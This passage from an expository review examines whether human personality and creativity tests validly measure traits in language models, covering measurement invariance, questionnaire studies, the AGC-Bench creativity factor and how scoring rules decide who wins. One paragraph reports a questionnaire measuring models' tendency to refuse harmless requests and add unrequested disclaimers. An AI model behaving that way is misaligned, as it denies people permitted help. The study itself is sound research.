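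Next, the test makers choose a target population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and give the items to a sample from it. They run a factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying traits that could explain why answers to some items rise and fall together. They rewrite or drop items that don't fit the theory and check the rest on data they had set aside. They can then score individuals from the same population and use the scores to predict behaviour. A seven-year-old who took the SAT, the American college admission test, would also get a score, but nobody would know how to interpret it.

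One of two problems that Sühr and colleagues describe with giving human tests to language models is population mismatch. The model doesn't belong to the population on which the test makers fitted their statistics, so the test items may relate to the trait differently. For example, GPT-4's 99th percentile on the Torrance tests is a ranking against 2,718 students. It shows how rare the score is among students, and the evidence for treating a rare score as a sign of creativity also comes from studies of people.

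The other problem is construct mismatch. The theory behind a test describes patterns in human lives, which involve bodies, childhoods and other people. Models may differ from one another in different ways than people do, and then the trait may not be worth measuring in them even if the statistics happen to look similar. In their review, Ye and colleagues compare this to a known mistake in cross-cultural psychology, where researchers used a questionnaire from one culture in another without checking that the concept meant the same thing there.

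Sühr and colleagues use a definition of validity that the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed in 2004, which is stricter than Messick's. Under it, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Fluency on the Alternative Uses Test, the number of uses listed, can fail the causal condition. The number a person lists in two minutes depends partly on how readily ideas come to them. But in several of the comparisons with chatbots, the researchers told the chatbot how many ideas to give, so its fluency score would only have reflected that instruction. Those researchers sensibly didn't compare fluency. It is much harder to tell whether originality scores meet the condition.

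### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a formal way to state what must hold before they compare scores across groups. Suppose that the score on one item depends on the trait in a straight line:

X = a + b·t + e

Here X is the score and t is the test-taker's level of the trait, which nobody can observe. The intercept a is the expected score when t is zero, and the loading b is how much the expected score rises when t rises by one unit. The noise e is everything else that affects the score, such as a lucky idea. Real relationships can be curved, but a straight line is enough to show the problem.

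The psychometrician William Meredith gave the standard definition of measurement invariance in 1993. A test is invariant if F(X | t, g) = F(X | t) for every trait level t and every group g, where F is the probability distribution of the score X. If a test is invariant across people and models, then people and models with the same trait level have the same distribution of scores.

Suppose instead that a = 2 and b = 1 for people, while a = 3 and b = 0.2 for models. Leaving out noise, a person with t = 1.2 scores 2 + 1.2 = 3.2, and a model with t = 1 also scores 3 + 0.2 = 3.2, although the person has more of the trait. If t is normally distributed among people with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a model at the human average scores 3.0. A person needs t = 1 to match that, and about 84 per cent of people fall short of it. Researchers would report that the model beat 84 per cent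 of people, when it had no more of the trait than the average person. The scores can also understate a model's level of the trait. A model with t = 3 scores 3.6, which a person reaches with t = 1.6.

Weaker forms of invariance permit weaker comparisons. Under metric invariance, the loadings are equal but the intercepts may differ. A one-point gap between two models then reflects the same difference in the trait as a one-point gap between two people. The gap between the average model and the average person, however, is

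(a for models − a for people) + b × (average t of models − average t of people),

and the scores alone can't show how much of it comes from the intercepts. Only under scalar invariance, where both the intercepts and the loadings are equal, does the gap in averages reflect a gap in the trait. Time limits on the AUT could make the intercepts differ, because they cost slow typists ideas and cost a chatbot none.

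Researchers can estimate loadings without observing t because the trait affects the correlations between items. If the noise on different items is unrelated, and the researchers scale scores and trait to a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two items equals the product of their loadings. Two items with loadings of .60 should correlate at .36, and two with loadings of .25 at about .06. With three or more items, the researchers can calculate each loading from the correlations.

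To test invariance, researchers fit a factor model to each group separately and check that it fits. They then force the loadings, and afterwards the intercepts, to be equal across groups. If the fit gets much worse, invariance does not hold. The procedure needs a group of test-takers who differ from one another, which is easy to find among people but hard to define for a language model.

### What the questionnaire studies found

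Most of the empirical support comes from questionnaires in which test-takers rate how well statements describe them or how much they agree with them. Sühr and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that comparing a model's average scores with those of humans is a weak test, because it is easy to pass. Human averages on the Big Five lie near the middle of the five-point scale (2.89 to 3.66 in one sample). Questionnaires usually word about half the items in reverse, so a program that answers "agree strongly" to everything averages about 3, which is within the human range.

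Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, tested whether models tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. They gave 50 Big Five items to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken the questionnaire online. They reversed the scores on the reverse-worded items, then measured the gap between each respondent's scores on those items and on the others. A consistent respondent has a gap near zero, as people did on average, and one who strongly agrees with everything has a gap of 4. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had gaps of about 1.5, which hardly anyone in the human sample matched. GPT-4's gap was 0.6, larger than 89 per cent of people's but not statistically unusual.

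The team then gave the three models a newer 60-item questionnaire, the BFI-2, telling each model to answer as one of 100 invented people ("I am a vegan", "I have a marketing job"). In human data the items fall into five clean blocks, one per trait, but none of the models reproduced them. On an index of how well the five-trait theory fitted the answers, where .95 or more is acceptable, GPT-4 reached .58 at best and Llama 2 .32.

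People also scored poorly on this index, with .71 on a similar questionnaire. But when the researchers split each trait into its three narrower parts, as the test's designers do, the human fit rose to .90 while GPT-4's stayed at .55 or below. Cronbach's alpha, the usual reliability statistic, was .92 for GPT-4 and .94 for Llama 2, compared with .87 for people, so anyone who checked only reliability would have thought the questionnaire worked better on models.

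The 2026 paper by Sühr and colleagues includes an example closer to creativity, the item about being inventive. Among 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was .60, so the trait accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was .25, or about 6 per cent of the variation. The analysis had to exclude 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way in every run.

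This evidence is weaker than it looks because the 100 runs came from one model with the same instructions, so they differed only through the randomness in how the model picks words. If one person took the questionnaire a hundred times, the small variations in their answers would probably not group into five traits either, though that person has a personality. The example shows that repeated runs of a model do not behave like a population of people. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is disputable, but they argue that an item that fails this way can't measure personality in models, whatever the reason for the failure.

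Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, had the same difficulty and tried to vary the runs by changing the temperature. They gave two questionnaires to 365 people in Britain and about 400 times to each of three GPT models. One questionnaire covered six broad personality traits, including honesty and humility. The other covered dark traits such as sadism and entitlement. It came out after two of the models' training data ended, so those two could not have memorised it.

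The human answers fell roughly into the expected traits, with a mediocre fit of .75. GPT-4 Turbo's answers varied too little to analyse. The answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the dark-trait questionnaire shared too little variation for any underlying factor to exist. On the general questionnaire, the strongest factor in both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-worded items, which have only their wording in common.

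Peereboom and colleagues also considered what they would have reported if they had only compared average scores, as most studies do. GPT-3.5 would have looked alarming, because it scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty and on what the questionnaire calls entitlement rage. GPT-4 would have appeared to pass a validity check, because its honesty scores correlated negatively with its dark-trait scores (−.22 to −.24), as they do in people (−.33 to −.57). The correlational evidence that Cronbach and Meehl recommended can therefore appear to support a test's validity even when the items behind the scores have no coherent structure.

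Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, found a similar pattern with a different method. They gave 17 models scales for sexism, racism and moral values, and treated each model as one individual. The scales correlated with one another much as theory predicts. For example, models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of .47). But the answers were unstable. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, one small model kept the same answer on only 19 per cent of the sexism items.

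Jung and colleagues then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white house-hunters, and give advice on moral dilemmas. The test scores had weak or negative correlations with this behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled women's letters with words about warmth and generosity. The models with the worst letters and recommendations tended to have the best scores. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a letter doesn't. They used one task per scale and fewer than twenty models, so the size of the correlations is uncertain, but a scale that gives better scores to models that behave worse can't help people choose between them.

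Neither the 2023 study nor *Cognitive Phantoms* ran the full comparison of loadings and intercepts between people and models, because the theory must first fit each group and it never fitted the models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) got further with newer models, which were given information about real people and told to answer as them. The answers from Google's Gemma 4 grouped the Big Five items into the right five traits, however much it was told about each person. But no comparison between people and their imitations reached metric invariance. More than half of the items had clearly different loadings, and these were often stronger in the imitations, whereas GPT-4's loading on the inventiveness item was weaker than people's. Researchers therefore can't correct every model's scores in the same way.

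Some results are more favourable. Jung and colleagues report that a 2023 study by Greg Serapio-García and colleagues found a personality test reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models when the models answered as a range of invented people. Sühr and colleagues (2023) suggest that their own findings could differ because that study used a longer questionnaire (300 items) or different models. However, both this study and Zhang and Ma's show how well a model plays a person. That reveals little about the model's own traits, just as an actor's answers to a questionnaire as Hamlet reveal little about the actor's own melancholy.

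*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) dismisses factor analysis and invariance tests on model answers as "trivial and irrelevant" because human groups from different cultures often fail them too. This is a fair objection to using invariance to score how lifelike a model is, the practice the paper criticizes, but it doesn't justify comparing averages. Psychologists should hesitate to rank two countries on a questionnaire that isn't invariant between them. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies the same rule to models, arguing that the comparison can't be interpreted until researchers have shown at least scalar invariance, or its equivalent for rating scales.

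### Do the findings carry over to creativity tests?

Nobody appears to have published a test of measurement invariance between people and models for either the Alternative Uses Test or the Torrance tests. The case against those tests therefore rests on an analogy with questionnaires. The analogy is incomplete because questionnaires collect self-descriptions, whereas creativity tests require the test-taker to produce ideas. If a model gives an original use for a brick, that use is original however the model would rate its own inventiveness. Ye and colleagues observe that validation of ability tests lags behind that of personality tests, and Peereboom and colleagues list abilities among the things they did not test.

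Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gives the best reason to think that self-description is the problem. Contreras wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and gave them to 25 models. The answers formed five stable factors that did not match the Big Five. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' ordinary replies. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated only .09 on average with these ratings, although the human raters and a panel of LLM judges agreed reasonably well about the replies (.51). So models describe themselves badly even on a questionnaire made for them. This may explain much of the failure in the earlier studies, in which case that failure is weak evidence about performance tests.

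Performance tests can still measure different things in people and models. Zhang and Ma also gave models classic decision problems. One tests anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to sway an estimate, by asking about the number of African countries. People who don't know the answer drift towards the number they have just seen. Qwen 2.5 Max answered 54, the correct figure, in 99.95 per cent of cases. The item measures susceptibility to suggestion in people, but in this model it measures whether a fact was in the training data. The model's correct answers therefore don't show that it resists anchoring.

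If a school test works the same way for people and models, the same questions should be hard for both. The evidence is mixed. *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024) compared estimates of item properties, such as difficulty, from human and model answers to college algebra questions. The correlations were high, at .87 for GPT-3.5 and .78 for GPT-4, but repeated runs of a model covered a much narrower range of ability than the people did. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) tested 18 models on multiple-choice questions in three subjects and found weaker correspondence, too weak for models to replace pupils in trials of a new exam. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), models often preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but how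 much varies widely between tests. Invariance may therefore hold approximately for some ability tests and fail for others, so researchers have to check each test.

The closest thing to a check for creativity itself is a study by Domanti and colleagues of a process thought to underlie original ideas. Psychologists represent a person's knowledge as a network of words joined by association, such as tiger and lion. Creative people tend to have more flexible networks, with shorter paths between words and fewer closed-off clusters. ChatGPT-4o had a more rigid network than both the more creative and the less creative students, so the human pattern predicts that it would be less original than either group. It was less original than the more creative students but more original than the less creative ones. The team suggests that the students' motivation and the model's settings could explain this.

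The result comes from one model and two groups of students, so it can't settle much. It does show the risk of assuming that a link found in people also holds in models. Domanti and colleagues describe an earlier study that found rigid networks in several models and concluded from the networks alone that the models were less creative than people. The fourteen models in the previous section are further evidence that the links differ, because their average ranks on the DAT and the AUT correlated negatively, while the two tests correlate positively in people.

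*Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models* (2024) adapted the Torrance tests for models and found that the models' creativity scores were related to their personality scores, as they are in people. This would support the view that the tests measure the same trait in models if the personality scores were meaningful. But given how personality questionnaires behave on models, it is hard to know what the correlation confirms.

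Researchers could test directly whether the AUT measures the same trait in people and models by treating each object as an item, collecting originality scores from many people and many runs or many models, and comparing intercepts and loadings between the two groups. The published studies don't quite have the data for this. Hubert and colleagues used only two objects, too few to estimate the loadings without further assumptions, and Koivisto and Grassini used four but had only 33 chatbot sessions.

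Passing such a test would not prove that models' higher scores come from the trait. An advantage that raises a model's score on each object in proportion to its loading is mathematically identical to a higher level of the trait, since b × (t + d) = b·t + b·d. An invariance test can detect only an advantage that is not proportional to the loadings. If not having to type helps a chatbot about equally with bricks, forks and candles, and the loadings are similar, that help will be counted as greater creativity.

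### Claims that don't need a shared trait

Defenders of the product view can accept all of this and reply that they compare only the answers and never claimed that the trait was the same. This reply is right, and the questionnaire studies do not contradict it. Sühr and colleagues make a similar concession about benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models. They agree that benchmarks are useful for ranking models and object only to calling the result a measurement of intelligence.

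The concession weakens the product view more than it may seem to. People use creativity tests because listing uses for an object for a few minutes is supposed to indicate broader creative ability, and even in people the link to creative achievement is weak. Without a shared trait, a chatbot's score gives no reason to expect it to do well on any other creative task, or to expect a chatbot and a student with equal scores to write equally good stories. Sühr and colleagues make the same point about comparing models with people more generally, since a lead on one task may not hold on the next.

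## The case for validating tests afresh on models

When nobody has shown that a creativity test measures the same trait in people and models, researchers can either stop giving it to models or test whether it does. Psychologists face this choice whenever they give a test to people it wasn't made for. To use an adult questionnaire with ten-year-olds, they try out the items on children, check that the items still group as the theory predicts, and compare the scores with other measures. A third view of model scores treats models as another new population. A human test may be useful for them, perhaps as a measure of something slightly different from what it measures in people, but only data from models can show whether it is.

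Sühr and colleagues would rather design new tests for AI, but by their argument a human test would also be acceptable if it passed validation on models. They differ from the third view mainly in how likely they think that is. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) state the third view most generally in *Machine Psychometrics*. They want to treat AI systems as "psychometric subjects" without assuming that they are "psychological subjects", so that researchers can measure stable patterns in a model's behaviour without first deciding whether it has a mind.

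### Lessons from infants and animals

The methods for validating tests afresh on models come from psychologists who study babies and animals, since neither can take a test designed for adults. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) builds on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. An English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their favourite toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air than at one in which it rests on a surface. They seem to know that things fall, and may drop toys because of poor motor control.

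A fairer test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, but they may just have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it much safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

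Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fair, one of which is to impose human limits on the machine. For example, changes to a picture that are too faint for people to see make image classifiers mislabel it, and some researchers took this as proof that the classifiers work quite unlike human vision. One team required the changes to work even after the picture had passed through a model of the human retina. The changes that still made the classifiers label a cat as a dog also made it look like a dog to people who saw the picture briefly.

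Researchers can also impose the machine's limits on people. For example, a classifier that has to pick from a fixed list of labels may call a meaningless pattern a crossword puzzle. When people had to pick from such a list, they agreed with the classifier more often than chance. Finally, researchers can give people and models versions of the task that suit them, just as experimenters reward rats with water and adults with money.

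Some creativity comparisons have already adjusted the limits on chatbots or people. Koivisto and Grassini imposed a human limit on chatbots by holding them to three words per idea. Carolus and colleagues gave people more time and clearer instructions, which removed part of the chatbots' lead. That part reflected how people perform under pressure more than what they are able to think of.

Firestone mostly discusses machines that fail where people succeed. On creativity tests, the worry is more often that an impressive score may be misleading. The standard warning is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retold the story in her December 2025 keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, written up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. An official study in 1904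 found the horse's abilities genuine, and most experts believed it. By 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst had shown that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans was using small changes in the questioner's expression to know when to stop tapping.

Mitchell draws six principles from this tradition. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human traits in machines, run control experiments that test rival explanations, vary the test items, look for the mechanism behind the answers, distinguish performance from competence, and both study errors and publish negative results. She thinks AI researchers neglect control experiments the most.

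Her longest example shows how much work a single control can involve. In a 2007 study, babies watched a puppet struggle up a hill while another puppet either pushed it up or pushed it down, and nearly all of them reached for the helper. Five years later, a second team noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scenes. In their version, the babies preferred whichever puppet appeared in the scenes with bouncing. The 2007 study's lead researcher then argued that the second team's scenes had hidden the climber's goal. In 2024, a replication in 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper.

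Comparisons of people and models on creativity tests can have hidden confounds. The length of GPT-4's answers may be one in the study by Hubert and colleagues, and comparing answers of equal length would control for it.

### How the same test can overrate and underrate a model

Mitchell's own group found both errors on one test, ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change based on a basic concept, such as inside and outside, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzles to people and to three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Claude and Gemini), and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid.

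When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. In the other cases, the models' rule was wrong or fitted the examples without using the intended concept. The models received the grids as text, with a number for each colour, and Gemini's rule for a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes relied on properties of the numbers. Counting only correct grids would have overstated the models' grasp of the concepts. The models' rules nearly always described the grids they had produced, so the rules probably reflect how the models solved the puzzles, though Mitchell calls such explanations only a first approximation to the mechanism.

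When the models were given the puzzles as pictures, their scores instead understated their reasoning in some cases. They did badly, but sometimes they stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it, for example because they got the size of the grid wrong.

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, describe how arithmetic tests can underrate language models. A language model reads text in chunks, and common numbers such as 100 and 99 are single chunks, which makes a sum like 100100100 + 999999 awkward. When researchers reduced this problem, models' arithmetic improved greatly. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to early studies of whether dogs can keep track of hidden objects. Dogs failed the standard test, but researchers later found that the container used to move the reward was distracting them, and they did better on other tests.

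The human side of a comparison needs checking as well. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against "anthropofabulation", or scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. In its study, 117 people answered questions from nine AI benchmarks on topics such as irony, dark humour and moral judgement. On average, they agreed with the official answer 69.7 per cent of the time. On one two-way task, judging whether a remark was supportive, they agreed 45 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, so a model that matched people would have looked incompetent.

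### AGC-Bench and its creativity factor

Controls like these test one explanation at a time. Validating a test for a population also requires giving many measures to many test-takers to see which scores go together. The largest attempt to do this for creativity in models is *AGC-Bench* (AGC stands for artificial general creativity). Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) searched 3,101 papers, found 497 separate benchmarks for AI creativity, and got 78 datasets running. Their analysis uses the 67 text-based ones.

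They sorted the 67 into six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, stories, figurative language, and humour. One task is a version of the DAT. In another, the model must free a jammed metal drawer using objects such as an ice cube tray and a paint roller. The team ran 83 models released between 2024 and 2026 on up to 50 items per dataset and scored each dataset as its original paper did, correcting for the LLM judges' leniency. Claude Opus 4.7 came first overall, followed by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The order changed between domains. For example, Kimi K2.5 led in problem solving but did not reach the top five in any other domain.

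The team then asked whether the six domains reflect one ability or several. Each model had six domain scores, each of them an average over that domain's datasets. If every score has a variance of 1, there are 6 units of variance to explain. When the domains are unrelated, no factor can account for much more than 1 unit, and when they correlate perfectly, a single factor accounts for all 6. In between, if every pair of domains correlates at r, the strongest factor accounts for

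1 + 5r

units. Beaty and colleagues found 4.89, which is 81.5 per cent of 6 and implies an average correlation of about .78. The other factors accounted for less than half a unit each. In random data of the same size, the strongest factor rarely got above 1.53.

They call this factor C, by analogy with *g*, the general factor in intelligence tests. It hardly changed when they left out the stories (the largest domain) or analysed random subsets of 60 models. It also appeared separately in the datasets scored by a formula (73.6 per cent of the variance) and in those scored by LLM judges (85.5 per cent), so it isn't a product of one kind of scoring.

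A factor that runs through every task might just be general ability, so the team next tested discriminant validity. The overall AGC-Bench score correlated .55 with accuracy on letter-string analogies that use scrambled alphabets, their measure of reasoning, and .62 with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. They conclude that creativity in models is related to reasoning and knowledge but separable from both.

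### What else the factor could be

One would expect a large common factor if some models are better overall than others. The 83 models range from small ones with a few billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to the best commercial systems of early 2026. If a psychologist tested six-year-olds and adults on drawing, spelling and long jump, a single factor, age, would explain most of the differences. Among the 42 models whose size is public, the overall score correlated .69 with the number of parameters. The correlation fell to .37 when the team counted only the parameters active at any one time, so size is only part of the explanation. Developers also improve models in other ways that help with nearly every task.

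Models also share much of their training. Seven of the top thirty are versions of Claude, and most developers train on overlapping collections of internet text. Two models may therefore do well on the same tasks because they learned from the same material. Psychologists usually try to avoid a similar problem in human studies by not sampling many siblings.

Averaging the datasets before the factor analysis also makes the factor look stronger than the links between individual tests. Each domain has about eleven datasets on average. If every pair of datasets correlated at only .26, averages of eleven would correlate at about .80, because averaging reduces what is peculiar to each dataset and keeps what they share. The 81.5 per cent therefore describes six averages, and the links between individual creativity tests could still be quite weak.

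This may help explain why Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityPrism*, reached a different conclusion. They tested 17 models on nine tasks and, according to Beaty and colleagues, found that performance correlated more within domains than across them, which suggests that creative ability in models may not generalise. Both results can be true, because tasks can correlate most strongly within a domain while all of them still share a common factor. AGC-Bench has many more models and tasks, so its evidence for some common factor is better.

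The way the datasets are scored is a further problem. Of the full set of 78, 58 use a formula as their main score, and some of these formulas check for an exact match with a correct answer or count the words an answer shares with a reference text. Rewarding similarity to a reference text favours expected answers over original ones. Such tasks may involve creative material, such as metaphors or jokes, but a high score reflects something closer to comprehension than to invention.

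Beaty and colleagues tried to rule out general ability by subtracting from each domain score the part that letter-string accuracy predicts. The strongest factor still explained 76.8 per cent of the remaining variance. They ran this check for reasoning only, and neither the main paper nor the appendices contain one that removes reasoning and knowledge together.

Even that analysis might not have told them much, because a factor can still explain a large share of the remaining variance after most of the factor itself has been removed. Their appendix also compares the overall score with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines public tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and work with software tools. The rank correlation across 74 models is .77. If the index is related to the six domains only through what they have in common, removing it would take away about 59 per cent of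 that common variance (.77 squared), but the strongest factor would still explain about two-thirds of what was left. The same calculation for the letter-string analogies gives 76 per cent, almost exactly what the team found, so the assumption seems reasonable. A single factor would survive in either case, so its survival can't show that most of C is something other than general capability.

The rank correlation of .77 with the index is more informative, because the index mixes reasoning with knowledge and is therefore a better control for the claim that creativity in models is separable from general capability. Beaty and colleagues treat it as a secondary check for that same reason, since they wanted a purer measure of reasoning. The overall score shares 59 per cent of its variance with general capability by the rank correlation and 45 per cent by the ordinary correlation (.67). In people,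 intelligence and divergent thinking correlate at about .25, a shared variance of 6 per cent. Part of the gap exists because an average of 67 datasets is much more reliable than a short test, but creativity scores still look less distinct from general ability in models than in people.

About half of the variance is left over, and some of it could be creativity. The best evidence for this comes from an outside set of human ratings of 1,862 answers to creative tasks. Each model rated the same answers, and models with higher AGC-Bench scores agreed more with the human ratings (a correlation of .66). The correlation was still .34 after controlling for the reasoning and knowledge tests. This second figure measures specificity, which is how well a test predicts an outcome beyond what general capability already predicts. The result is modest, about 12 per cent of the variation that the other tests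 leave unexplained. The outcome is also skill at judging other people's ideas, which does not necessarily mean skill at producing good ones.

A stronger design would put creative and non-creative tasks into the same factor analysis. If C is specific to creativity, the creative tasks should share something that arithmetic, translation and factual questions don't. AGC-Bench contains only creative tasks, so any ability that helps with everything will count as creativity. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that factors extracted from benchmark scores have little power to explain results or to predict how a model will do on a new benchmark. ADeLe, a method for evaluating AI, instead defines a moderate number of basic capabilities in advance.

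### Telling a model to be creative

Beaty and colleagues also offer a second kind of evidence that doesn't depend on differences between models. If a test measures creativity, an intervention that makes a test-taker more creative should raise the score more than one that improves their reasoning. People told to be creative give more original answers on divergent thinking tasks.

The team gave 18 leading models five tasks, telling them once to be creative and once to be effective. The creative instruction raised scores by 1.40 standard deviations after a correction for length, and 99.4 per cent of the answers still passed a check by three LLM judges. The team also compared answers from ten other models with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning raised scores by only 0.34 standard deviations.

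Both figures are in standard deviations of the gain across models, not of the scores themselves, so a small improvement that every model makes can produce a large figure. The creative instruction therefore had a more consistent effect than the reasoning mode, but its effect was not necessarily four times as large, especially as the two experiments used different models.

The scoring also favours the creative instruction. Programs score the five tasks by how novel and varied the answers are, which is what a model will aim for when told to "be creative". The comparison instruction was to be effective, which the programs don't reward. The validity check removes answers that miss the task, but it doesn't measure how useful the remaining ones are. So the experiment is good evidence that the scores respond to attempts at originality, but weaker evidence about creativity under the standard definition.

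The prompting experiments also used only these five tasks, which rank models differently from the 67 datasets. Across 80 models, the two rankings correlate at .56. Ministral 8B, a small model, ranked 69th on the large benchmark and third on the five tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14th to last. Beaty and colleagues explain that the five tasks favour highly novel ideas, whereas the larger benchmark captures "broader competence". This explanation is reasonable, but it weakens the case for using the prompting results to show that the large benchmark measures creativity.

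### The same tasks given to people

The five tasks (the Alternative Uses Test, generating scientific ideas, solving design problems, completing metaphors and writing a short story) also allow a comparison with people. After removing off-task answers, the team had 201 people and 80 models. The best person scored .65 and the best model, Kimi K2, .53. Their ideas for a brick were oddly similar. The person suggested using it as a visual aid for a class on updating one's devices, and Kimi K2 suggested a pocket "dumb-phone" for digital detox holidays.

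The best person's lead over the best model means little, because the highest of 201 human scores will tend to beat the highest of 80 model scores drawn from a similar range. Beaty and colleagues add that people make up about the same share of the top thirty as of the whole sample.

A more important difference is that the tasks correlate more strongly with one another in models than in people. Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the average correlation between tasks, was .64 for models and .42 for people. With five tasks, that implies an average correlation of about .26 for models and .13 for people. The team concludes that creativity is more general across domains in models. Baer's argument that human creativity is specific to domains would predict the low correlation in people, but it doesn't imply that models would show the same pattern.

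The difference has two possible explanations. Each task may depend more strongly on a common trait in models than in people, in which case the loadings differ and the test is not invariant. Or the loadings may be the same and the models may vary more than the people do, as they would if the sample ran from small models to the best available ones. Both groups did the same five tasks, so an invariance test on the team's data could help show which explanation is right, though 80 models is a small sample for this.

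Until somebody does that, the factor found among models has no established connection to creativity in people. Calling it C suggests a parallel with human abilities that the data don't yet support. This is less damaging to the third view than to the other uses of human tests, because a test validated on models can help researchers rank models even if what it measures has no exact human counterpart. But it can't support the claim that the best person is still ahead of the best model, because that claim puts people and models on one scale.

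## How the rating of ideas changes who wins

To compare people and models, researchers have to score their lists of ideas. Psychologists developed the standard scoring methods for people, who give a handful of short ideas before time runs out. A chatbot usually has no time limit and gives many ideas in long, polished sentences. These differences raise some kinds of score and lower others, so the choice of method can determine whether people or models score higher.

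### Adding up, averaging and picking the best

Scorers of the Torrance tests count the answers that qualify as original, and Olson and colleagues add up rarity points on the Alternative Uses Test. Both totals grow with the number of answers. Suppose a student lists four uses for a fork, and raters give them 2, 2, 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. A chatbot lists twelve uses, ten rated 2 and two rated 3.

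| Scoring rule | Student | Chatbot | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of ratings | 11 | 26 | Chatbot |
| Mean rating | 2.75 | 2.17 | Student |
| Best single idea | 4 | 3 | Student |

The chatbot has the higher total score, although none of its ideas scores as high as the student's best. If the researchers had told it to stop at four ideas, it might have scored 2, 2, 2 and 3 and lost under every scoring rule.

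Raw flexibility and originality scores also depend heavily on fluency in human testing, so *Beyond Cognitive Support*, a study of university students who solved problems with AI, used ratio scores. Ratio scores do not always remove a model's lead. On the last Torrance activity, GPT-4 led in the share of its answers that scorers counted as original, which does not depend on how many answers it gave.

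Scoring only the best idea brings back some of the advantage of a long list. If each idea has a 2 per cent chance of impressing the raters, a list of 16 has a 28 per cent chance of containing at least one impressive idea, and a list of 44 has a 59 per cent chance.

Those lengths are realistic. In their study of word networks, Domanti and colleagues asked 81 psychology students to say aloud as many original uses as they could for a shoe and a fork, with three minutes for each object. They gave 81 separate ChatGPT-4o chats the same instructions, including the time limit, but could enforce the limit only on the students. For both objects combined, the students averaged 15.6 ideas and the chats 43.8. The least productive chat gave 35 ideas, and the most productive student gave 36.

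Two trained raters scored every idea from 1 to 5, and the team split the students into a more creative and a less creative half by their average ratings. The more creative half averaged 2.11 and gave 19.1 ideas each, while ChatGPT-4o averaged 1.99. Adding up the ratings instead of averaging them would have put ChatGPT-4o ahead, with about 87 points per chat against about 40 for each of the more creative students. On each participant's three best ideas, the more creative students still led, 2.59 to 2.25, although each chat had more than twice as many ideas to choose from.

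Someone has to decide which answers are valid before any are scored. In *ChatGPT as a Competent Enough Judge in Validating Responses*, Kucwaj and Kroczek had six students check 1,245 uses for a paperclip, a rubber band and a newspaper against written criteria. The criteria excluded vague answers, such as using a rubber band as a "weapon", and implausible ones, such as replacing a broken fan belt with one. The students accepted 83 per cent of the answers on average but were unanimous on only 58 per cent. If each had accepted 83 per cent at random, they would have been unanimous on about 33 per cent, so the criteria left a lot to individual judgement. GPT-4o, using the same criteria, agreed moderately with the students (a rank correlation of .44 with the number of students who accepted an answer).

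A strict check is likely to remove more human answers than model answers, since people in a hurry write one word where a chatbot writes a sentence. When Beaty and colleagues had LLM judges remove off-task answers from the tasks that people and models shared, 98.8 per cent of the models' answers and 96.0 per cent of the people's answers passed. Removing weak answers lowers a person's total but can raise their average, so whether the check favours people or models depends on the scoring rule.

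### Rarity and distance

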